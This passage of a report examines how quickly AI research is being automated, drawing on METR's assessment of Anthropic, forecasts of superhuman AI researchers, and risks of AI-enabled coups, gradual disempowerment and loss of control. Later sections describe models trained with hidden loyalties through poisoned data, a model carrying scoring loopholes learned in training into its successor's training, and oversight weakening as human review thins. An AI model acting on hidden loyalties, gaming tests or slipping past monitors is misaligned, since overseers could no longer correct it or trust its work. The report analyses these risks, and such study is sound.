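But Anthropic also had a reason to want a lower figure, because its safety policy attaches obligations to a doubling. METR is somewhat independent of both interests. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for future access, which is a more plausible source of bias than money, but nothing in the published account suggests that it softened its main conclusion.

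### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the reason is plausibly automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. By the time it is met, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring AI activity throughout its own development work.

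In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2", so its models had not reached the threshold. METR reviewed the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but the margin was far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

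Anthropic's share prospectus described the matter differently. Cotra wrote on 6 November that the prospectus had said that week that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thought METR's evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November.

Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November to say that it had crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company based this on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do in response.

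The determination is weaker evidence of a doubling than it may seem, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic could cross the threshold even if its measured pace had not yet doubled and Tadepalli's objection about compute was unresolved. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest earlier rate. If Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, a comparison with a faster period would give a smaller speedup. Still, Anthropic had good reasons to delay this statement, and it made the statement after looking at data that nobody outside the company has seen in full.

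### What other companies' data show

Naam's November 2026 criticism concerns the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. He starts with records of tasks that OpenAI and Google researchers gave to AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure is higher than the one OpenAI reports because Naam adjusted for unclear instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

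Naam compares these figures with time horizons predicted from capability scores. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the difference arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the predictions are still three to four times too long.

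These gaps confirm that a time horizon is not the length of job that AI can take over. They are much weaker evidence about whether progress has sped up, because models can fall far short of a prediction and still be improving faster than before. AI can also speed up research even if it performs badly when working alone, and METR found that most of the gain at Anthropic came from AI that assisted people.

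Naam's evidence on growth bears more directly on METR's finding. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This suggests that benchmark gains do not fully carry over to real work. But people tend to give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which can hide an improvement, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November releases. Naam also has no comparable data from Anthropic, the only company in which METR measured a doubling.

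He accepts that Anthropic has accelerated and attributes much of this to catching up with the frontier. The steady public index is consistent with that view, because it tracks the best released model from any company, and one developer can catch up quickly without making the frontier advance faster. That explanation is less convincing if Anthropic keeps its faster pace after taking the lead. It appears to have done so, judging by Models 2, 3 and 4, but these are not in the public index, and nobody has published comparable data on OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models.

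### A faster pace or a pace that keeps rising

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, meaning it could not keep accelerating without more people or chips. METR's assessment does not contradict that estimate, because AI could double the pace of research once and the pace could then hold steady or slow again. Anthropic also made its progress while its compute was growing, so that progress isn't evidence of what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

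A compounding loop would make the line on the graph keep getting steeper. METR found evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it could not rule out a much faster pace within the next six months. It saw no sign that algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data would stop progress over the next year, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it received more information and has little confidence in its conclusion. The data cover a single year at one company, and the last three models on the line are unreleased. That is enough to make a speed-up likely, but too little to distinguish a lasting change of pace from the start of an intelligence explosion.

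## How soon AI research could be fully automated

The fourth premise is about timing, and the argument works only if "near-term" means before institutions could realistically adapt. A legislature can take years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it, and treaties usually take longer. If full automation arrives before the end of 2028, the current US president will still be in office and most governments will have roughly their present powers and staff. If it arrives in the early 2030s, there will be time for an election or two and some new laws. Full automation in the 2040s might be just as dangerous, but it would not be near-term.

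*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, needed an update within its first year. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates are often predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "automated coder" for the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At that point, people could still be choosing every experiment. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

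A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more demanding milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A company at that point could still benefit from keeping its human staff.

The event Jack Clark describes is an AI system training a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. But Clark (2026) expects in *Automating AI Research* that the first example could be a proof of concept with a model well short of the frontier, which would not shift power by itself.

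General intelligence is even broader, because it includes work far from AI research. Lifland and colleagues call a system "top-expert-dominating AI" if it is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. For general intelligence, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics and a combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

| Event | Forecaster and date of forecast | Predicted date | Method and condition |
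|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median mid-2028 | Model and judgement |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Several extrapolations and a model, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, September 2026 | March 2028 | Company target, with no probability attached |
| Successor trained without people | Clark, May 2026 | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Judgement from benchmark trends |
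| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | As for the superhuman AI researcher |
| General AI | Metaculus and Manifold, cited December 2025 | 50% by 2030 | Combined forecasts |
| General AI | AI academics, 2023 | Median 2047 or 2116 | Survey, with the date depending on the definition |

The two dates in the last row come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Respondents also gave very different answers when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year it would reach a given probability. These results are better evidence that most academics had not settled on a forecast than that automation is far away.

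In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who thinks governments or companies may slow development would therefore expect later dates than the project forecasts.

The group's simplest method for forecasting the automated coder shows how sensitive these dates are to the assumed doubling time. It defines the gain as the factor by which AI speeds up coding, minus one, and assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 in August, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed for an automated coder at 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months, until around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027.

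Clark relies more on benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On a test of fine-tuning open models, however, the best systems reached only about half the human score. Clark argues that most AI research is unglamorous engineering and that AI already excels at it, but accepts that AI has not yet produced a change as important as the Transformer. Benchmarks also stop showing improvement once scores get close to 100%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

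### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra starts from METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Rodriguez describes a sequence in which progress keeps accelerating. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace. The next two years' worth might take six months, the two years' worth after that three months, and another two years' worth six weeks. Anthropic would then make six years of progress in ten and a half months.

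That result depends on each step taking half as long as the last. If each step took 80% as long, the same six years of progress would take about 23 months. If the pace doubled once and then stayed constant, it would take three years. Anthropic has completed only one such step, so nobody has been able to measure the ratio between one step and the next.

In the simple model of the loop, a small difference in the returns to research, r, has a large effect on the pace of progress. Counting software alone, efficiency doubles about four times in two years at the old pace. For each further set of four doublings to take half as long as the one before, r must be about 1.33. For each to take a fifth less time, r must be about 1.09. The available estimates of r are far too rough to distinguish these values. The model also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true at Anthropic.

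Cotra's extrapolation assumes that shortages of compute, data and ideas will stay mild, which METR's tentative view of bottlenecks only weakly supports. Her own account of diminishing returns also counts against the extrapolation, because labour uplift would have to grow even faster to keep raising the pace of progress than to hold it at double. If Tadepalli is right about compute for experiments, Anthropic would also have to add chips fast enough. Superintelligence within a year is therefore possible if everything in the loop continues to go well, but the data don't give enough reason to expect it.

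### Extending Anthropic's automation index

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the index that Anthropic uses to rate how much of its research AI does. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the same data and projected that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in late 2027.

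The series is very short. It starts in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and nearly all of the rise in the share of work that Claude led came within six months. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027, and new technologies usually spread along a curve of this shape.

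A larger difficulty is that the index measures work that Claude leads under human supervision, so people would still supervise everything even if that share reached 100%. The next level up, full autonomy, stood at zero throughout, so a forecast of near-full automation assumes that work will move into a category for which there is no trend. The figures could also change for political reasons. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that they would probably shift if developers agreed to slow down.

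The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI doesn't automate the process that connects them. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He points out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and deliver new versions only moderately faster. His argument explains why a rising index need not lead to full automation. It is less convincing as a prediction that people will keep their part in research, because the share that AI leads has risen so quickly. Narayanan himself says that the software precedent is no guarantee.

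### The forecast for 2027

Todd says his result agrees with other methods. Lifland and colleagues published several on 10 November, and most of them do point to 2027.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match the acceleration METR found | Median February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
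| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on one company's data and several use METR's assessment. An error in that assessment would affect several rows.

The earliest date also comes from a model that had just predicted badly. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They kept the simulated histories that matched the new figure and looked at what happened next in them. This is a reasonable way to update the forecast if the model is sound. But the mismatch may mean that the model is wrong, in which case the few matching histories could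 be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but could not reach strong conclusions.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

The best-known forecast in this field is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated that superintelligence would follow about a year later, with wide margins of error.

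AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for the superhuman coder, although many readers took 2027 as the team's central prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing the scenario would have been annoying.

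In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events and found that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario correctly predicted that AI would take over much of the coding in early 2026. It was nearly right that China would lag by six months, which the group now measures at about seven. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by then and that the leading American company would be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff. The group's largest numerical error was overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI.

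The forecasters graded their own work, and the grades depend heavily on the measure used. For real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that the scenario overestimated the length AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Closing a hundredfold gap takes nearly seven doublings, or a little over two years if the length doubles every four months.

The group has also moved its dates back and forth. In November 2025 Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that general AI was not coming in 2027, or at any time in Trump's second term. The next month the group published a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its old one. In August 2026 Eli Lifland still thought his original median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than his old model's date of late 2028. By November he thought AI would probably surpass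 human researchers in 2027. Swings of several years within twelve months show how loosely the evidence constrains the date.

Forecasters have also underestimated acceleration. Greenblatt and METR's own team expected much less of it at Anthropic than METR found. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be tested too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of it coming true at around 6%.

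### Who changed their minds in November

METR published its assessment on 5 November, and several forecasters revised their dates within weeks. Kokotajlo, who had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, joined his colleagues in expecting one in 2027. Rodriguez reports that the assessment made Greenblatt think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Buck Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

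Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, revised his forecast less. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He complains that others were making up for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. These forecasters were all responding to the same heavily redacted document, so their revisions shouldn't count as independent evidence.

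Tadepalli (2026) grew uncomfortable with the conclusions people drew from METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that evidence about automating AI research does not bear on the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. People who expect a long wait usually think this step depends on collecting data in fields outside AI. METR's assessment gives someone who held that view before November no reason to abandon it.

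### The case for later dates

The strongest argument for a slower timeline is that Anthropic has sped up but the acceleration may not last. Part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which at first used a small share of compute. If it uses 1% of a developer's compute, the developer can increase it tenfold by adding 9% to the total. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much compute overall. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, therefore predicts that growth in time horizons, which was then about tenfold a year, will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

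Rising costs could also slow AI progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Garicano and Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If budgets stop growing as fast as costs, progress slows even with better AI researchers.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that in both fields a tireless and highly capable system can find many easy gains that people have missed. The comparison is stronger for methods that researchers can test quickly and cheaply than for those that require large training runs, because mathematicians can check a proof without such a run.

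These arguments suggest that 2027 is early for full automation of AI research, and even more so for general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence that full automation will come later than the early 2030s. Even the analysis that predicts a slowdown gives a median estimate of three years until general AI.

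## How control of AI research could concentrate power within a country

The fifth premise is that the gains from faster AI research go to only a few people, or that the systems escape human control. On the first possibility, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy.

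### Why seizing power takes many people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers to arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep power stations running, and these people can refuse. The Forethought argument starts from the premise that this need for cooperation restrains rulers under any constitution. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the restraint works in the security forces. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their police, and individual soldiers and police officers may disobey an order they find intolerable. A government that mistreats the people it recruits from also risks its own forces revolting, or standing aside while someone else overthrows it.

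The next premise is that AI could replace this cooperation. A system able to plan operations, run a ministry, break into computer networks and control weapons would do the work of many accomplices, and nobody would have to persuade, pay or frighten it. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*, Dario Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that repression with AI needs far fewer people than traditional state control, and that democratic governments could also turn such tools on their own citizens if safeguards erode.

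This premise is demanding because AI has to replace people in the particular jobs where a refusal would stop the coup. A plotter who can automate the tax office but still needs 50,000 soldiers has to persuade the soldiers. Similarly, automating most of a research project may not speed it up much if the remaining work still depends on people.

The last premise is that only a few people will control such systems when it matters. If many rival groups had equally capable AI, each could use it to detect and resist moves by the others. The research loop could upset that balance by putting one developer well ahead of the rest, and that developer's leaders would decide who used its more advanced AI.

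### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could get AI to work for it. In the simplest, AI systems openly obey one office-holder. Officers in most democracies swear loyalty to a constitution or a crown and must refuse plainly unlawful orders. An automated force would have only the duties its developers trained into it. A head of government could plausibly argue that a weapon must never disobey its commander, and so obtain an army that would also carry out an order to close the parliament.

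Hidden loyalties are harder to spot. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to behave normally in tests and for customers but to serve that person when an opportunity comes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions a rogue employee who subtly alters training data so that the loyalty passes from one generation of models to the next. This becomes more dangerous once models build their successors, because one act of tampering might then be enough to carry the loyalty forward. While people build each model, the employee has to keep tampering or hope that nobody cleans up the data.

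Something similar but cruder has already happened. Stix and colleagues cite reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at one point gave its Grok 3 model a standing instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seems to have confirmed this. Anyone with access to such an instruction can read it and delete it. A loyalty trained into a model's weights is much harder to find, and a model used only internally has no outside users who might notice odd behavior.

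Exclusive access to an AI can concentrate power even if the AI has no special loyalty to the group that controls it, as long as nobody outside the group has anything comparable. Stix and colleagues point out that a company may open an internal model to all its staff, to selected teams, to a few leaders or, in the extreme case, to the chief executive alone. The internal version may also lack the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests.

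Companies have good reasons to restrict access to some AI capabilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. A tool that finds weaknesses in computer networks helps defenders repair them but would also help criminals, so releasing it to everyone could be reckless. However, the restriction lets a private company choose who gets a capability that few governments can match. The risk of a coup depends on who is in the group. It is lower if the group includes independent security firms, several public agencies and outside evaluators, who can watch one another, than if the same number of people all answer to one executive.

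### A head of government and a chief executive

A head of government who wanted to stay in power illegally would already have most of what a coup requires, because the armed forces, police and intelligence services take orders from the government and most officials obey by default. AI that obeyed the head of government could do the work that people refused to do, for example by running surveillance that intelligence officers considered illegal or by replacing civil servants who resigned in protest.

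Such a leader still lacks an automated state, since soldiers, judges and election officials are still people in 2026. The leader also depends on a developer to supply the AI and on the developer's staff to train it to be loyal, and developers sometimes refuse. *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column by Mukunda, describes a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over the company's refusal to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. Such a refusal protects the public only if the government cannot find another supplier or force the first one to comply.

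A company's chief executive sees the strongest models first and controls the staff and compute needed to alter them, but commands no troops and has no legal authority over anyone outside the company. Police can enter the company's data centres, and a utility can cut off their electricity. The government can also give the company orders, as the US Commerce Department did in mid-2026 when it told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models.

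Mukunda compares the AI companies with the British East India Company, which minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and ruled much of India for more than a century. It had an army of about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice the size of the British army. No AI company has a comparable force, although Mukunda suggests that, judging by the role of drones in Ukraine, it might not need one. The precedent also shows the limits of a company's power, because Britain took over the company's lands and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

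A company executive has no armed force and would probably have to use the state's. Software sold to the military with hidden loyalties to the executive could make this possible, but only after the military had given that software enough control. Stix and colleagues also describe how power could shift without a plot, as a government comes to rely on one company's AI for its most important strategic work and the people who control the AI increasingly make the real decisions. Sharma and Monalisa see an early form of this in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, arguing that public authority increasingly works through systems that private companies build.

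A politician and an executive acting together would be more dangerous than either alone, since the politician has lawful command and the executive has the technology. Both would still have to trust the AI, because replacing everyone who might disobey them would also remove the people who could notice that the AI was not following their orders.

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly documented attempt to seize a state in any of these ways. *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025), published in February 2025, used the word "coup" more loosely. It applied the word to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team under Musk, which was dismissing officials and planning to replace them with AI. Salvaggio argued that automation gave the team an excuse to bypass Congress and public debate. That is a serious charge about democratic control, but it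 concerns the use of AI as a justification. The AI of that time could not have done the officials' jobs, let alone taken over by force, so the episode does not test the Forethought argument.

### What the research loop adds

A technological lead usually shrinks as employees change jobs and rivals copy published methods and study released products. The loop could make a lead grow instead, because the leading developer would have the best AI systems doing its research. Suppose a company starts three months ahead and its AI doubles its pace of progress, while a rival continues at the old pace. A year later, the rival would need another 15 months to get where the leader already is. If the leader moves only 1.4 times as fast, the lower of the estimates for Anthropic, the gap grows to about eight months. If the rival sped up equally, the gap would stay at three months.

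The leader would also have a reason to stop sharing its best models. Stix and colleagues argue that income from customers could become small compared with the value of a vast automated research staff, and that selling access would help competitors catch up. So far, frontier developers have had a financial reason to keep selling access, because they depend on customers and investors to pay for their chips. A company would need large reserves or a government sponsor to withhold its best products for long.

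Shorter delays are already normal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The three unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic are a more recent example. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that such models are hard to govern because the public and officials generally cannot see how companies use them, and because most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system.

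Faster progress also lets a company conceal more by delaying a release. Stix and colleagues give an example in which algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, but AI raises the gain to ninefold. Because nine is three squared, the company makes two years of normal progress in one. They call this a tripling of the rate, but in the usual sense it is a doubling, much like the one METR estimated for Anthropic. If the company delayed its releases by six months, its internal model would be a year ahead of the public one, measured at the normal pace. If the gains came entirely from software, the company would not need to build a conspicuous new data centre, so outsiders might see no warning.

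Automating AI research also removes people who could object. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa report that some current Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Employees like these can leak documents, refuse a task or strike, and a company that needs them has to take their objections seriously. If AI did most of the research, a few loyal staff could keep the work going. Stix and colleagues add that developers could train AI systems not to strike.

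This loss of internal opposition had hardly begun in 2026. People still supervised all the research that Claude led at Anthropic, and they would notice many kinds of tampering if they had access to all the work and enough time to check it.

### How much a short lead is worth

Exclusive access may not last long enough to matter. The leading developers tend to be only months apart, and open-weight models also follow within months. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it and nobody can withdraw it. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which the AI Futures Project puts about seven months behind the American leader. On this view, a would-be dictator would soon face opponents with AI that is nearly as good.

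The reply is that a lead of a given number of months is worth more when each month brings more progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year at the old pace, and the gains apply to running models as well as training them. Suppose also that one company is three months ahead of every rival and has a quarter of all the compute in use. The right-hand column of the table compares the work its AI can do with the combined work of all its rivals' AI.

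| Pace of progress, compared with the old pace | What a three-month lead contains | Advantage in efficiency | Leader's AI work, compared with all rivals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months of old progress | 1.3 times | 0.4 times |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.7 times | 0.6 times |
| 4 | 1 year | 3 times | equal |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 16 times | 5 times |

If the leader is three months ahead, its rivals together can easily outmatch it at the old pace of progress. At four times that pace, the same three-month lead makes the leader equal to all of them combined, and at ten times it far exceeds them. Efficiency also understates the difference if the newer system can do things that the older ones cannot do at all, such as break into a particular network.

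METR's estimate for Anthropic corresponds to the second row, where the rivals still have the advantage. The objection therefore seems to hold at the pace of late 2026 and would fail only if progress sped up much more. The result also depends on the leader's share of compute. A leader with half the compute would exceed its rivals combined even at the old pace, because it would own as many chips as they do and use them slightly better.

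A plotter would also have to seize power within the three months, before rivals reached the leader's present capabilities. If the plotter succeeded, the rivals would catch up too late to defend the democracy, and the new regime could close the data centres of those in the country. Open-weight models offer some protection because people could keep running copies outside the regime's reach. But a copy is of little use without chips, and whoever controls the large data centres can run far more copies.

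### From capability to power

A large lead in AI does not automatically give anyone influence over a country. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing new methods, building products with them, early adoption, and later changes in how people live and work. He stresses that the gap between models and products is large, and warns that a model's test scores don't show whether a product is useful. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. Training a better language model is invention, using it to build a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most advances in generative AI have so far been inventions, and that wide diffusion is still distant.

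The same stages apply to a coup. A model that could in principle command an army can't do so until the army buys it, connects it to weapons, tests it and changes its chain of command. Each step involves officials who can question it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of the pair's view, calls this a long causal chain between more capable AI and its effects on society, and argues that the risks arise when people deploy AI. Farrell and Shalizi make a related criticism in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that people who predict general AI often write as though human institutions would collapse as soon as they encountered it.

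*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. That leaves open how long the gradual period would last. A more specific answer is that a coup would need AI to be adopted in only a few places, one of which is the developer itself. A developer can adopt its own AI quickly because nobody has to sell it to them, and Anthropic handed much more of its research to Claude within a few months. Slow diffusion elsewhere could even help a plotter, because courts, newspapers and public agencies would have no comparable AI to detect or resist the plan.

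Physical power is a harder obstacle, because software cannot guard a building or detain a crowd. Somebody has to manufacture robots and drones, fuel them and move them into place, and factories take time to build no matter how capable their designer is. Cyberattacks could disable an opponent's communications, but a new ruler would still have to keep the trains, hospitals and tax offices running. This objection is strong against the chief executive acting alone but weaker against the head of government, who already commands physical forces and needs AI only to replace those who disobey.

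The level of automation in those forces is therefore a better warning sign than any AI benchmark. As long as people drive the vehicles and fire the weapons, a leader with excellent AI still has to persuade them. But if a state replaced most of them with machines under one person's control, even a modest AI system might be enough for a coup.

### Losing leverage without a coup

Citizens could also lose power without a plot or a sudden jump in AI capability, a process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. That dependence gives the people in charge a reason to keep the population educated, healthy and willing to cooperate. If AI does the work, they argue, that reason weakens.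 Citizens also find it harder to steer these systems, because they have less money to spend and can no longer win concessions by withholding their labour.

A government that lives on taxes from people's work needs a productive population. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies, it would lose much less by neglecting schools or ignoring protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Because these states need little from ordinary taxpayers, they can spend their money on buying the loyalty of the elite and the army instead.

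Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on the government for their living while the government depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. They make a similar point about using the state to protect culture from AI, because a government that can decide which machine-made messages people see could use that power against its critics.

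The process could stop at "relative disempowerment". People might be richer than ever, with low crime and efficient public services, while AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians, and votes changed little. Under "absolute disempowerment", people would struggle to get basic necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is enough to damage democracy as defined at the start of this report.

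The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Oil money has helped many autocrats, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries no longer work, yet politicians court them because they vote. People who already have strong political rights may therefore keep them after their work stops mattering. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that neither case tests their claim, because no society has ever had to manage without the work of nearly everyone. That is true, but it also means they have no example of the full process happening.

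They also assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises in scenarios of this kind. A society in which wages collapse and institutions fail might not manage to keep building data centres. Angry voters might also stop the process while their votes still counted. The companies would have money to resist them. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single Democratic primary in New York in 2026. They backed different candidates, though, so the spending is better evidence that they want political influence than that they are working together.

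Kulveit and colleagues use workers' share of American national income as a measure of gradual disempowerment. When they wrote, that share had stayed near 60% for more than a century, so the process had not visibly begun. A research loop could produce AI able to do most jobs sooner, but businesses would still have to adopt it, and the argument about slow diffusion applies fully here. Gradual disempowerment is therefore less likely in the next few years than in the following decades. Its early stages could still matter sooner, because every job in the police, the army or the civil service that passes to a machine leaves one fewer person who can refuse an illegal order.

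## How self-improving AI could escape human control

The fifth premise also covers a future in which AI systems stop following anyone's intentions and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Unlike a coup, even a highly automated one, this could happen without anyone wanting power.

Developers keep control of a model by noticing when it misbehaves, retraining it and, if necessary, switching it off. They also work on alignment, which means making the model pursue the aims they intend. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating AI research would weaken this control.

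### How the research loop could weaken control

A model that helps build its successor may write some of the successor's training tasks, the programs that score its attempts, and the tests of whether it is safe to use. Any of these can pass on flaws. For example, a model that has learned in training to pass tests by any available means may leave the same loopholes open when researchers ask it to write a scoring program, and the successor will then learn to use them. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Careless work could have the same effect without any intent to cause harm.

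People would also check a smaller share of the work. If a team can review 1,000 changes a week and AI raises the laboratory's output from 1,000 to 10,000, the team can review only a tenth of them. Random checks would still catch a fault repeated in 20 places about 88% of the time, but they would catch a single bad change only 10% of the time. People who no longer do the research may also lose the expertise to recognise faults. AI systems could do the checking instead, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use them reliably for this.

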